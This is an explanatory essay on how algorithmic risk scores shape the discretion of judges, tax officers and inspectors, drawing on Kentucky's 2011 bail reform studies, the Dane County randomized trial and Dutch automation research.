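# Risk scores and official discretion: how algorithms that flag people for fraud or re-offending shape the decisions of judges, tax officers and inspectors

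## How a score can steer a decision that an official still makes

Public bodies in many countries use statistical tools to estimate how likely a person or business is to do something the authorities want to prevent, such as missing a court date, committing another crime, claiming a benefit wrongly or under-reporting income. This estimate, called a risk score, may be a number or a category such as "high". Judges in the United States see risk scores when they decide on bail, and tax and benefit agencies use them to choose which returns and claims to examine more closely. In most of these settings an official still makes the final decision and may disagree with the score. It is hard to say how much that freedom matters in practice, because a score can shape a decision at several points, some of them before the official opens the file.

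### From data to outcome

A risk score can be simple to calculate. The economist Alex Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool used in more than 40 American counties. It gives each of nine risk factors a whole-number weight and adds them up. The weights come from a regression, which estimates how the features of 750,000 earlier cases relate to misconduct. Other tools are much harder to understand. Albright describes COMPAS, which predicts re-offending, as a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, while *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) calls it a rule-based system. If specialists describe the same tool so differently, a busy judge is unlikely to know how it works.

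In an invented case, a man is arrested for shoplifting. He missed a hearing two years ago and has another case pending, and a risk tool gives him 7 points for these facts. The tool's designers have set the cut-offs, the scores at which a case changes category, at 6 and 11, so he is in the "moderate" category. The judge's screen shows this category and a recommendation, which is the action the designers advise for people in it. Here they advise release without money bail, so he would not have to put down a sum to leave jail. The judge reads the police account, listens for a few minutes and decides. If she sets money bail anyway, that is an override. If he is released, the court can see whether he comes to his hearing, but if he stays in jail because he cannot pay, nobody learns what he would have done.

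In a tax or benefits office, the sequence usually starts earlier, with a flag that marks a case for attention because its score or profile meets a set condition. The flag informs the selection decision, which is the choice of whom to check. An official then investigates and decides the outcome, such as whether the claimant must repay anything.

A recommendation adds a value judgment to a prediction. If a defendant has a 15 percent chance of missing court, deciding whether that is low enough for release requires judging how bad a missed hearing is compared with a month in jail, which data cannot settle. Albright calls this step a normative mapping from predictions to actions, and points out that many different recommendations are consistent with identical predictions. Someone other than the judge in the courtroom has to choose among them.

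### Why officials have discretion at all

In the standard account, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) called public employees "street-level bureaucrats" if they deal directly with citizens and have a wide say over the benefits and punishments those citizens receive, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. Their street-level discretion is the freedom to choose among lawful outcomes in an individual case. Lipsky argued that these choices together become the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

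Lipsky doubted that more rules mean less discretion. Welfare regulations were so extensive and changed so often that caseworkers could be held to little beyond the basic eligibility rules. Police officers could not arrest people for every infraction they saw. When rules cover everything but working time is limited, officials choose which rules to invoke.

A shortage of time shapes officials' decisions as much as the wording of the law does. Street-level workers learn to respond to each person individually, but their caseloads make this impossible. So they sort people into types and treat everyone in a type the same way. Lipsky accepted that some of this mass processing is fair and sensible, and some is favoritism and stereotyping. A risk score is mostly an alternative to these shortcuts. An overworked official who already relies on rough categories has an obvious reason to accept a ready-made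 one.

Lipsky did not want to eliminate officials' discretion, writing in 1980 that "we are not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines. He thought many situations were too complicated for a programmed format and that people want more than consistency from officials. Uniform sentencing might reduce inequities, for example, but people also want a court to notice what is unusual about the person in front of it. His third reason was that discretion props up workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the workers hold the key to their well-being.

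### From the street to the screen to the system

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced what happened to the officials who awarded Dutch student grants. The officials had once known most of their applicants and decided nearly everything. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

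Computers came in during the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But standard letters required standard categories of decision, which in turn required standard information. By the early 1980s the officials could accept or reject the decision that the computer proposed, and Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they pressed a button to accept. Then a 1986 statute set out the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person judged the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this kind of office a screen-level bureaucracy. When applicants began to enter their own data, the clerks began to disappear. The office was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff build and maintain systems and handle almost no individual cases.

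Dutch officials also lost some discretion over speeding fines from 1990. A camera photographs the license plate and a computer sends out a fixed fine. Under the old procedure, a prosecutor could reduce the fine for a driver who showed that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law did not permit this.

Bovens and Zouridis saw gains in this, since an expert system's decision does not depend on whether an official noticed who came by car. But they worried that discretion had moved to people whom nobody thought of as having any. Programmers and legal staff had to settle what vague terms in the statute meant before a computer could apply them. They coded an interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses that the administrative court later rejected. This is system-level discretion, the freedom of those who design and configure a system to choose its data, target, cut-offs and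 recommendations, and the route each case takes.

Bovens and Zouridis's 2002 argument covers large offices that apply detailed if/then law to thousands of similar cases, and they left open whether it extends to work such as policing. It fits bail poorly, because American bail law sets a goal, the lowest bail that will secure court appearance and public safety, and a judge has to weigh how to meet it. Risk scores tend to be used for decisions like this, which are hard to automate fully. An official therefore still decides, in roughly the position of the Dutch grant officer around 1980, with a proposal on the screen and the formal power to refuse it.

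### Who decides which cases an official sees

Eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that the Dutch systems had become larger and more closely linked. Computers decided 77 percent of child benefit applications in 2014, and about 90 percent of the 11 million annual tax returns. Tax officials handled the other returns by hand, but fraud-risk rules in the system selected which ones. Child benefit claims went to a civil servant if they had a fraud tag, or if they had an international element and the databases held too little information.

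Zouridis and colleagues argue that technology removes some discretion and structures what is left. A Dutch inspector who assesses small businesses still has discretion over the returns she receives, but she has no say in which ones she receives. The tax administration also has "green lanes" for taxpayers whose record or profile suggests minimal risk, and these taxpayers get less scrutiny or none. The argument also implies, without quite stating it, that an official who receives a file because of a fraud flag starts with a suspicion and has to reason away from it.

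Ministers and senior managers must approve each new application or link between systems. This gives them less control than the formal hierarchy suggests, because in both agencies the decision rules were so deeply embedded in old software that even the IT experts could not isolate them.

Zouridis and colleagues also report research that fits their thesis badly. Koopmans-van Berlo and de Bruijn found in 2004 that inspectors working under "e-enforcement" had less leeway but acted strategically to protect what remained. Bovens and Zouridis had argued that technology shifts discretion, but Jorna and Wagenaar found in 2007 that operational staff were still free to interpret the rules, and concluded that technology conceals discretion. In their account, reports, work instructions and management statistics replace the conversations in which lawyers and managers used to learn how staff were reading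 the rules, so they stop noticing that staff still interpret them. Officials who cannot change a program's output can sometimes change the data they enter. A record with hardly any overrides of a risk score could therefore come from officials who follow the tool or from officials who have learned to enter data that produces the score they want.

*Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. It distinguishes the discretion that rules grant, the discretion that officials use and the discretion that they perceive themselves to have. Automation lowered perceived discretion. It was also associated with stricter application of the rules and, contrary to the researchers' expectation, with more attention to the views of others, such as fellow inspectors. But the loss of perceived discretion did not account for either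 change, and the study found no evidence that automation alters enforcement by curtailing discretion. The survey measured only how free inspectors felt, so it cannot establish how free they were. It does suggest that asking officials whether they still feel in charge is a weak test of how a system affects their decisions.

### Four settings

"Using an algorithm" covers arrangements that have little in common. Albright orders them by how heavily the decision relies on the tool:

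1. The official receives no algorithmic information.
2. The official receives a prediction.
3. The official receives a prediction and a recommendation.
4. Rules based on the algorithm dictate the outcome.

Much of the research showing that algorithms outperform people compares setting 1 with setting 4. Courts seldom face that choice, because the judge will still make the decision. Studies of tools in use compare setting 1 with setting 2 or setting 3, often without distinguishing between the two. Albright isolates the step from setting 2 to setting 3. In Kentucky, she found that adding a lenient recommendation to an existing score increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

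Her scale describes decisions on outcomes, but a fraud office also selects whom to investigate, so it needs a separate position on the scale for each. The tool may dictate who is investigated (setting 4) while the investigator decides each case without seeing a score (setting 1). The agency can then truthfully say that a human makes every decision against a claimant, even though a computer singled her out for investigation.

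Officials sometimes follow a score because it draws on better information than they have. They may also follow it out of automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, even against contrary evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Another possible reason is selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice more readily when it fits what one already believes about a group. An official prone to this might override scores often and still make the results less fair, by accepting the harsh scores of people he already distrusts and questioning the rest.

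### Ten thousand claims, three hundred checks

An invented benefits office shows how much a scoring tool's designers decide before any caseworker opens a file. The office receives 10,000 claims and has enough staff to check 300. Unknown to anyone, 500 of the claims are wrong, 400 by €200 each and 100 by €3,000 each. A tool scores every claim from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to contain an error of any size. Of the 100 claims that score 90 or more, 40 are wrong, as are 50 of the 200 that score in the 80s and 110 of the 700 that score in the 70s. The hit rate is the share of checked claims in which staff find a problem.

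| How the office picks its 300 checks | Claims with a flag | Wrong claims found | Hit rate | Correct claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, no tool | none | 15 | 5% | 285 |
| Cut-off at 90, spare checks at random | 100 | 49 | 16% | 251 |
| Cut-off at 80 | 300 | 90 | 30% | 210 |
| Cut-off at 70, random draw among flagged claims | 1,000 | 60 | 20% | 240 |
| New target (large errors only), top 300 scores | 300 | 45 | 15% | 255 |

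The tool is useful because, with the cut-off at 80, it finds six times as many wrong claims as a random draw. But it also flags 210 people who did nothing wrong for investigation, and it misses 410 wrong claims, which no official will look at.

Raising the cut-off to 90 increases the hit rate among flagged claims to 40 percent but finds fewer wrong claims overall, because most of the spare checks are wasted. Lowering it to 70 flags 1,000 claims, more than the staff can handle, so someone has to choose 300 of them to check. The table is based on a lottery, but the office could instead let caseworkers pick the files that look suspicious to them, which would bring back street-level discretion and its stereotypes.

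In the last row, the designers change the target, meaning what the score predicts, to large errors only. The 300 claims with the highest scores now include 30 large errors and 15 small ones. The hit rate falls by half, but the money at stake doubles, from €46,000 (10 large errors and 80 small) to €93,000. Suppose small errors are typical of shift workers whose pay varies from week to week, and large ones of claimants with an undeclared business. Under the old target, perhaps 200 of the 300 people under investigation are shift workers; under the new one, 60 are. The claims, the law and the staff are the same. Each caseworker is still free to find a claim correct, but none of them helped choose the target, which affects whether shift workers or business owners are investigated more.

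### Agreement is not influence

It is hard to tell whether a score has changed an official's decision, because an official who follows it might have decided the same way without it. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants in each of two courts. Judges in Court A release 90 of them but would have released 88 without the tool, so the advice led to two more releases. Judges in Court B release only 60 but would have released 30 without the tool, so the advice led to 30 more. The advice had a much larger effect in Court B, even though judges there rejected it four times as often.

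To measure a score's effect, researchers need to know what the same judge would have decided in the same case without it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (Alexander D'Amour, 2025) explains that an analyst can run an algorithm on old files to see what it would have recommended, but cannot rerun an official's decision. Researchers therefore need similar cases that officials decided without the tool. The cleanest way to get them is to assign cases at random to be decided with or without it. Failing that, researchers look for a policy change that happens to create a comparison, such as a recommendation that starts on a certain date for some defendants but not others. Averages can still mislead, because the release rate stays the same if a score leads judges to jail ten people they would have released and release ten they would have jailed.

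Decisions can change without improving, and it is hard to check whether they improved because the recorded outcomes depend on earlier human choices. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. For example, only defendants whom a judge released can fail to return to court. D'Amour found the same problem with small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the algorithm was stricter than the loan officer, but there were no records to check when the officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have made.

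Suppose judges released 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those 700, or 10 percent, missed court. An algorithm would also have released 700 people, including 500 whom the judges released, 30 of whom missed court. The judges kept the other 200 in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have come to court. If all of them had, the algorithm's failure rate would be about 4 percent. If none had, it would be about 33 percent. The judges' 10 percent falls between these two rates, so the data don't show whether the algorithm would do better than the judges.

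Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial way around this, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The analyst takes the people whom the most lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known, and estimates how the algorithm would have performed if it had released fewer of them.

A randomized trial is a better way to test whether judges decide better with the tool than without it. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for analyzing such a trial. In a hypothetical example, defendants are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000. Without the tool, judges detain 300, and 70 of the people they release miss court. With the tool, they detain 250, and 75 miss court. Because the groups were formed at random, each contains about the same number of people who would miss court if released. Whatever that number is, five more of them missed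 court in the group where judges had the tool, so those judges must have detained about five fewer of them. They detained 50 fewer people in all, so on balance about 45 of the avoided detentions were of people who would have come to court. The method assumes that a defendant's behavior depends on the decision itself and not on how the judge reached it. The data leave open whether 45 fewer needless detentions are worth five more missed hearings.

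The same problem arises in any decision that screens people in or out, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes. Analysts can estimate the missing outcomes, but every method depends on assumptions that nobody can verify, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy*. The invented benefits office can get outcomes more easily than a court, because it can check a claim without jailing anyone. But if it checks only flagged claims, it learns nothing about the other 9,700, and it will train the next version of the tool on people the old version picked. A modest number of random checks each year would show what the tool is missing. They would also lower the hit rate, so a manager judged on that rate may not want them.

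## Kentucky: the effect of adding a recommendation to a bail score

Kentucky judges already had access to a risk level for each defendant when a new law in June 2011 added a recommendation on how to use it. The calculation of the risk level stayed the same. Economists have studied the reform closely because most places introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes it impossible to tell which of them changed judges' decisions.

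### The 2011 reform

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviews the defendant and phones a judge within 24 hours. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges. The judge hears a description of the incident and the person's record, and sets bail within a few minutes. The state bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who cannot pay has no bond agent to help. *Who decides?*, an article by McKay (2025) for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes the case of Keith White, who was arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

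In 2011 the officer calculated the risk score from a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, which Albright reproduces. Totals of 0 to 5 points meant "low" risk, 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high", and the judge heard only the level. Suppose a woman with a job has another case pending (7 points), a misdemeanor conviction (2), a felony conviction (1) and a history of drug abuse (2). Her 12 points make her a moderate risk. But the checklist adds 2 points if the officer cannot verify that she has lived in the area for the past year, and verification required confirmation from at least five people, reached through her own cell phone. If only four people answer, her score rises to 14 and the judge hears that her risk is high.

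House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in the state's incarcerated population. It recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. A judge could still set money bail for anyone by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

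The legislature chose a very generous cut-off. It recommended lenient bail for all low and moderate scores, meaning those below 14, which covered about 90 percent of cases. Before the reform, judges had granted lenient bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching their existing practice would have recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4. With a cut-off of 2, the same checklist would have pushed judges toward setting money bail more often. Kentucky's legislators made this choice openly and wanted it to change what judges did, whereas programmers in the Dutch grant office had made such choices with hardly anyone noticing.

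### Beliefs or blame

It isn't obvious why a statutory recommendation of release should change the decision of a judge who already knows that the defendant is a moderate risk. Albright tests two theories. In one, a recommendation matters only because it gives the judge information about the defendant. This theory predicts no change in Kentucky, because the recommendation followed mechanically from a risk level that judges could already hear.

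In the other theory, the recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a visible mistake. Because of the selective labels problem, only a mistaken release can come to light. Albright's model therefore has the judge set money bail when

chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

where both costs are damage to the judge's reputation. In an invented case, money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping a man in jail, which would cost the judge 2 units of criticism, so its expected cost is 1. If she releases him without money bail, there is a 15 percent chance of misconduct, which would cost her 10 units, so the expected cost is 1.5. She sets money bail. Now the legislature recommends release, and she can point to the statute if something goes wrong. If this cuts the blame from 10 units to 6, the expected cost of release falls to 0.9 and she releases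 him, although she still thinks the chance of misconduct is 15 percent. The blame theory therefore predicts more lenient bail for low and moderate risk defendants, and no change for high risk defendants.

### Separating the recommendation from everything else

Albright's data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 18, 2011, when the state last adjusted the checklist, to the end of June 2013, shortly before it adopted a different tool. The new law was about 150 pages long and made other changes, including requiring police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Albright excluded those offenses because a change in who was arrested could be mistaken for a change in how judges decided.

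Albright's first method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in lenient bail for low and moderate risk cases and subtracts the change for high risk cases. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of anything else that affected all defendants at the time, such as a general shift in judges' mood. By this measure, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 percent, an increase of roughly 50 percent. The result was nearly the same whether or not she adjusted for the judge, the county, the charge and the defendant's characteristics.

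This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the reform. The data from before the reform fit this assumption, but they cover less than three months, a short time in which to spot diverging trends.

The other method, difference-in-discontinuities, uses only cases near the cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are almost equally risky, but after the reform only those with 13 came with a recommendation of lenient bail. Judges granted lenient bail to 16 percent of defendants with 14 points, and the rate was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cut-off. The recommendation does not account for the whole jump, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants just below the cut-off, and fewer of those defendants had a felony conviction. Both differences already existed before the reform, when there was no recommendation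 and the jump was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old jump from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points, or about 40 percent of the 16 percent baseline.

Both figures are upper bounds on the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had probably not been hearing before. For those judges, the estimates include the effect of hearing the risk level as well as the effect of the recommendation.

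To find out how common this was, Albright examined the boundary between low and moderate risk. The recommendation was the same on both sides, so any jump there came from the label alone.

| Boundary between risk levels | Jump in lenient bail before the reform | Jump after the reform | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

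If every judge heard the label after the reform, and the jump was smaller before it because some judges had not, then judges had already been using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases (7.9/9.9). The label was new in the other 20 percent. The 6.2 points are therefore the effect of the recommendation plus a fifth of the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high".

The label effect cannot have been very large. It was at most 8.1 points, even if it accounted for the whole 6.5-point jump before the reform and arose in only 80 percent of cases. A fifth of that is 1.6 points, which leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation alone. Dividing that range by the 16 percent baseline gives Albright's figure of 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases.

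The range is less certain than it looks because it is calculated as if the estimated jumps were exact. The jumps from before the reform rest on few cases, and the 2.0-point difference behind the 80 percent figure is not statistically significant. The range also depends on the assumption that judges who had ignored the label would respond to it in the same way as those who had used it. The 30 to 40 percent applies to defendants near the cut-off, who rarely got lenient bail in the first place. The original 50 percent is an average over all defendants with scores from 0 to 13, so the smaller figure should not be read as a share of it.

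Albright also looked at misdemeanor defendants with a score of zero, who had no missed hearings, no pending case and no convictions. The share of them given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. A judge can tell within seconds, without hearing the label, that such a person is low risk, so the rise is hard to explain by anything the judges learned about the defendants.

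Other decisions show the same pattern. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that judges' sentences shifted when someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by the guidelines. She also cites a study of US immigration detention, which found that releases fell by half after a tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

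### More lenient bail, but few extra releases

Megan Stevenson, a law professor and economist, studied the same reform before Albright did, and her results sound much less impressive. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low and moderate risk defendants released before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 points, to 100 percent. Within a couple of years, it had fallen below its pre-reform level.

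Albright counts decisions not to require money, while Stevenson and Doleac's figures are for people who got out of jail. Stevenson also looked at release without money bail, and her results are close to Albright's. According to The Intercept (2020), her 2018 study found that release without having to post bail rose by 13 points in the months after the reform.

Before the reform, judges gave lenient bail to about 31 of every 100 low and moderate risk defendants, but 63 got out. Many of the other 32 presumably paid, and judges may have eased the terms for some later, since in Kentucky the officer tells the court if a defendant has not posted bail after 24 hours. If the reform then spared 15 more people in every 100 from money bail but only 4 more got out, about 11 of the 15 would have got out anyway. This calculation is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that judges mostly waived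 money bail for people who could have raised the money. Those people kept their money and perhaps spent less time in jail, but the reform did much less for defendants like Keith White.

The citation rule may also have hidden part of the effect. If police stopped arresting people for minor offenses, the people they still arrested would have faced more serious charges on average. A simple comparison of release rates before and after the reform would then make judges look harsher than they were.

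Even when the recommendation had its strongest effect, judges still set money bail for more than half of the people for whom the law advised against it. The share released without money bail rose from 31 to 46 percent. Stevenson and Doleac found that the median judge granted such release to only 37 percent of low and moderate risk defendants. Some judges granted it to more than 70 percent and others to almost nobody, so a defendant's chances still depended heavily on which judge took the call.

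The effect also faded, with more than half of the initial increase in release without money bail gone by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that "judges were going back to their prior ways." Albright's estimates show that a recommendation can change judges' decisions, but not how long the change lasts, because her data end in mid-2013, two years after the reform began.

### Overrides for Black and white defendants

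A recommendation can also widen a gap between groups if judges override it more often for one of them. In slides on her Kentucky research, Albright reported that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores. Suppose the reform raised the share of defendants given lenient bail from 30 percent in each group to 50 percent for white defendants and 40 percent for Black defendants. Both groups would be better off, but a gap of 10 percentage points would have opened between them.

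Judges had ways of knowing a defendant's race even though they decided by phone. Albright listened to eight recorded calls and heard no explicit mention of race, but the officer gives the defendant's name, and during the study period the forms available to judges listed race and ethnicity. The state has since removed both from the forms.

The pattern is consistent with selective adherence but does not prove it. Two people with the same score can have very different cases, because the checklist covers only a few facts and the judge also hears the police account. Comparing override rates cannot establish whether judges had good reasons for their overrides.

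The finding affects which remedies make sense. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a commentary published by the Kentucky Law Journal, blames the disparities on risk assessment tools and suggests educating judges and perhaps overhauling the algorithm. A better algorithm would do little about this disparity, because it arises between people with the same score.

### Is it really about blame?

Albright's results are strong evidence that the recommendation affected judges by more than the prediction it conveyed, but weaker evidence that it worked by reducing blame, because other explanations also fit the increase. Judges may have felt that they ought to do what the legislature asked. Following the recommendation also took less effort, since judges had to give a reason only if they departed from it. Some judges may even have learned something about risk from the recommendation. A judge can tell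 from the label "moderate" that a defendant is riskier than one labeled "low", but not how likely he is to miss court, so she could have taken the legislature's advice as a sign that moderate-risk defendants were safer than she had assumed. The increase among people with no risk factors is evidence against this last explanation, but it is equally consistent with blame, obedience and convenience.

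Albright supports the blame theory mainly with anecdotes. New York judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a person given low bail later committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the risk assessment.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2024) offers better evidence on how judges think about blame. Sino Esthappan, a sociologist affiliated with the American Bar Foundation, interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban counties, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. The judges were openly afraid of releasing the wrong person. Those in one county talked about a rule, named after the local newspaper, that meant not wanting today's decision to put them in tomorrow's paper. One judge, whom Esthappan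 calls Hall, admitted that when he meant to release a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up, he used the score as a justification. Albright's model describes almost exactly this behavior.

But the judges used the score as cover only when it suited them. Most of the hearings Esthappan watched opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When the score was inconvenient, judges said "despite" the score and gave their own view of the case. One judge detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool did not take into account. The same judge said she ignored high scores for people like a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack. Other judges relied on scores because they were short of time, which supports the convenience explanation at least as well as the blame explanation.

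Esthappan also found that judges face no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggests. In Kentucky, this means a lenient recommendation protects a judge who wants to release someone but puts no pressure on one who doesn't. That would explain why the reform changed some decisions while the median judge continued to override the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

Esthappan concludes that risk scores mostly help judges justify punitive decisions. Kentucky's recommendation, however, made bail more lenient. Both can be true if the effect depends on whether the advice is lenient or punitive. Kentucky's only recommendation was lenient. Elsewhere, a high score can come with advice against release, and a judge who ignores that advice takes on extra blame. Esthappan's evidence is mainly what judges in other courts said about themselves a decade later, so it makes the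 blame explanation more believable but doesn't show how much of the Kentucky effect blame accounts for.

Blame is a weaker explanation for why that effect faded. The statute still advised lenient bail, so a judge could have pointed to it as easily in 2016 as in 2011. The state replaced the checklist in July 2013, which may have contributed. Esthappan, summarizing Stevenson's study, links the decline to declining support for the tool from the bureaucracy. If that is right, judges were responding partly to attention from the people who ran the courts, and returned to their old habits when they got less of it.

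Stevenson and Doleac put more weight on the fact that Kentucky's judges are elected. Voters who would punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime may never notice that she jailed someone harmless. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and two successive governors had pushed for bail reform, jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included risk assessment. The reform changed much more than the advice judges received, so the fall doesn't show that appointing judges made the difference. But it is consistent with the idea that a recommendation has a more lasting effect when the people who can end a judge's career want her to follow it.

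## Two bail studies that disagree about whether judges should overrule the score

The Kentucky studies measured whether a recommendation changed judges' decisions, not whether it improved them. Two other studies examined that question and seem to contradict each other. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a randomized trial suggested that a bail tool acting alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. In a large mid-Atlantic city, economists found that nine out of ten judges did worse than the tool when they overruled it.

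### The Dane County trial

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner holds a first hearing. Most of the research calls these officers judges. The judge chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person leave jail without paying anything, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before being released.

In 2017 a county council, worried about racial disparities among other things, decided to introduce the Public Safety Assessment and test it at the same time. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge, prosecutor and defense lawyer could see the tool's output in a randomly chosen half of hearings, and the researchers then allowed two years for follow-up (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). According to Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of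 Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, this was the first randomized trial in real courts of how risk scores affect judges, although experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

The tool uses the person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second component, the decision-making framework, converts these into a recommendation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the tool, notes that local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the recommendation for each combination of scores. Their choices usually reflect local policy goals, state law and the services available.

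### How much of the agreement was influence

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. They could work out the tool's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

| Tool's advice and judge's decision | Judge did not see the tool | Judge saw the tool |
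|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

Judges matched about 70 percent of the recommendations they had not seen, so most of the 75.5 percent agreement would have happened without their seeing them. Much of that 70 percent could be chance, because both the judges and the tool favored signature bonds in most cases. Two unrelated sets of decisions with the same proportions would match 57 percent of the time.

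These figures are easy to mix up. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, says that judges with access to the tool followed it 70 percent of the time. In the table, 70 percent is the rate for judges without access.

The 5.6-point rise in agreement combines two shifts in opposite directions. When the tool advised cash bail, judges imposed it in 43 percent of cases if they had not seen the advice and 52 percent if they had. When it advised a signature bond, seeing the advice reduced the share given cash bail from 15 to 11 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The overall share of people given cash bail hardly moved, from 25.2 to 25.6 percent. The larger shift adds to the evidence from Kentucky, where the only recommendation was lenient, because judges in Dane County responded to harsh advice as well.

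The full trial showed an effect in the same direction. Among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, Griffin and colleagues found that showing judges the tool reduced signature bonds by 13 percentage points, from 58 to 45 percent. Most of the people who would otherwise have received signature bonds got cash bail of $500 or less.

### Different decisions, same outcomes

None of this had a measurable effect on outcomes. After hearings with the tool, 28 percent of people went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27 percent after hearings without it, a difference well within chance. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

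They offer two explanations and call both guesses. One is that the tool predicted poorly in Dane County. People with high risk scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. But this comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If judges released some people with high scores because of something reassuring in their cases, the tool will look weaker than it is.

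The other explanation is that bail deters very few people. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to post, say, a small cash bail. The rest would behave the same way whatever the judge decided. At a score of 5, the tool moved 13 people in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. If 5 percent of those 13 respond to bail, the change prevents misconduct by fewer than one person in 100, far too few for a trial of this size to detect.

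The unchanged number of jail days is easier to explain, because in the interim data the tool mostly changed who got cash bail, while the number of people who got it stayed about the same.

### The judge, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone

To compare the quality of decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new offense. They add the two up as

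total cost = false negatives + *w* × false positives

where *w* is how bad one false positive is compared with one false negative.

They first compared judges who saw the tool with judges who didn't, and found no significant difference in either kind of mistake, whether the defendants were men or women, white or non-white. Seeing the tool also didn't make judges noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

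The tool alone is harder to evaluate because it never decided a case alone. The comparison is possible because the judges were more lenient than the tool. In 195 of the 943 hearings without the tool, it would have advised cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so the researchers could see how those people behaved. If a quarter of them committed a new offense, the same rate as in the whole sample, following the tool's advice would have avoided 49 false negatives but added 146 false positives.

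In another 89 hearings, the judge imposed cash bail and the tool would have advised a signature bond. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. At best for the tool, all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, and following its advice would have avoided 89 false positives. Even then, the tool would have produced 57 more false positives than the judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the same logic but draw on both halves of the trial to narrow the range. They conclude that the tool alone would have produced substantially more false positives, with no clear difference in false negatives.

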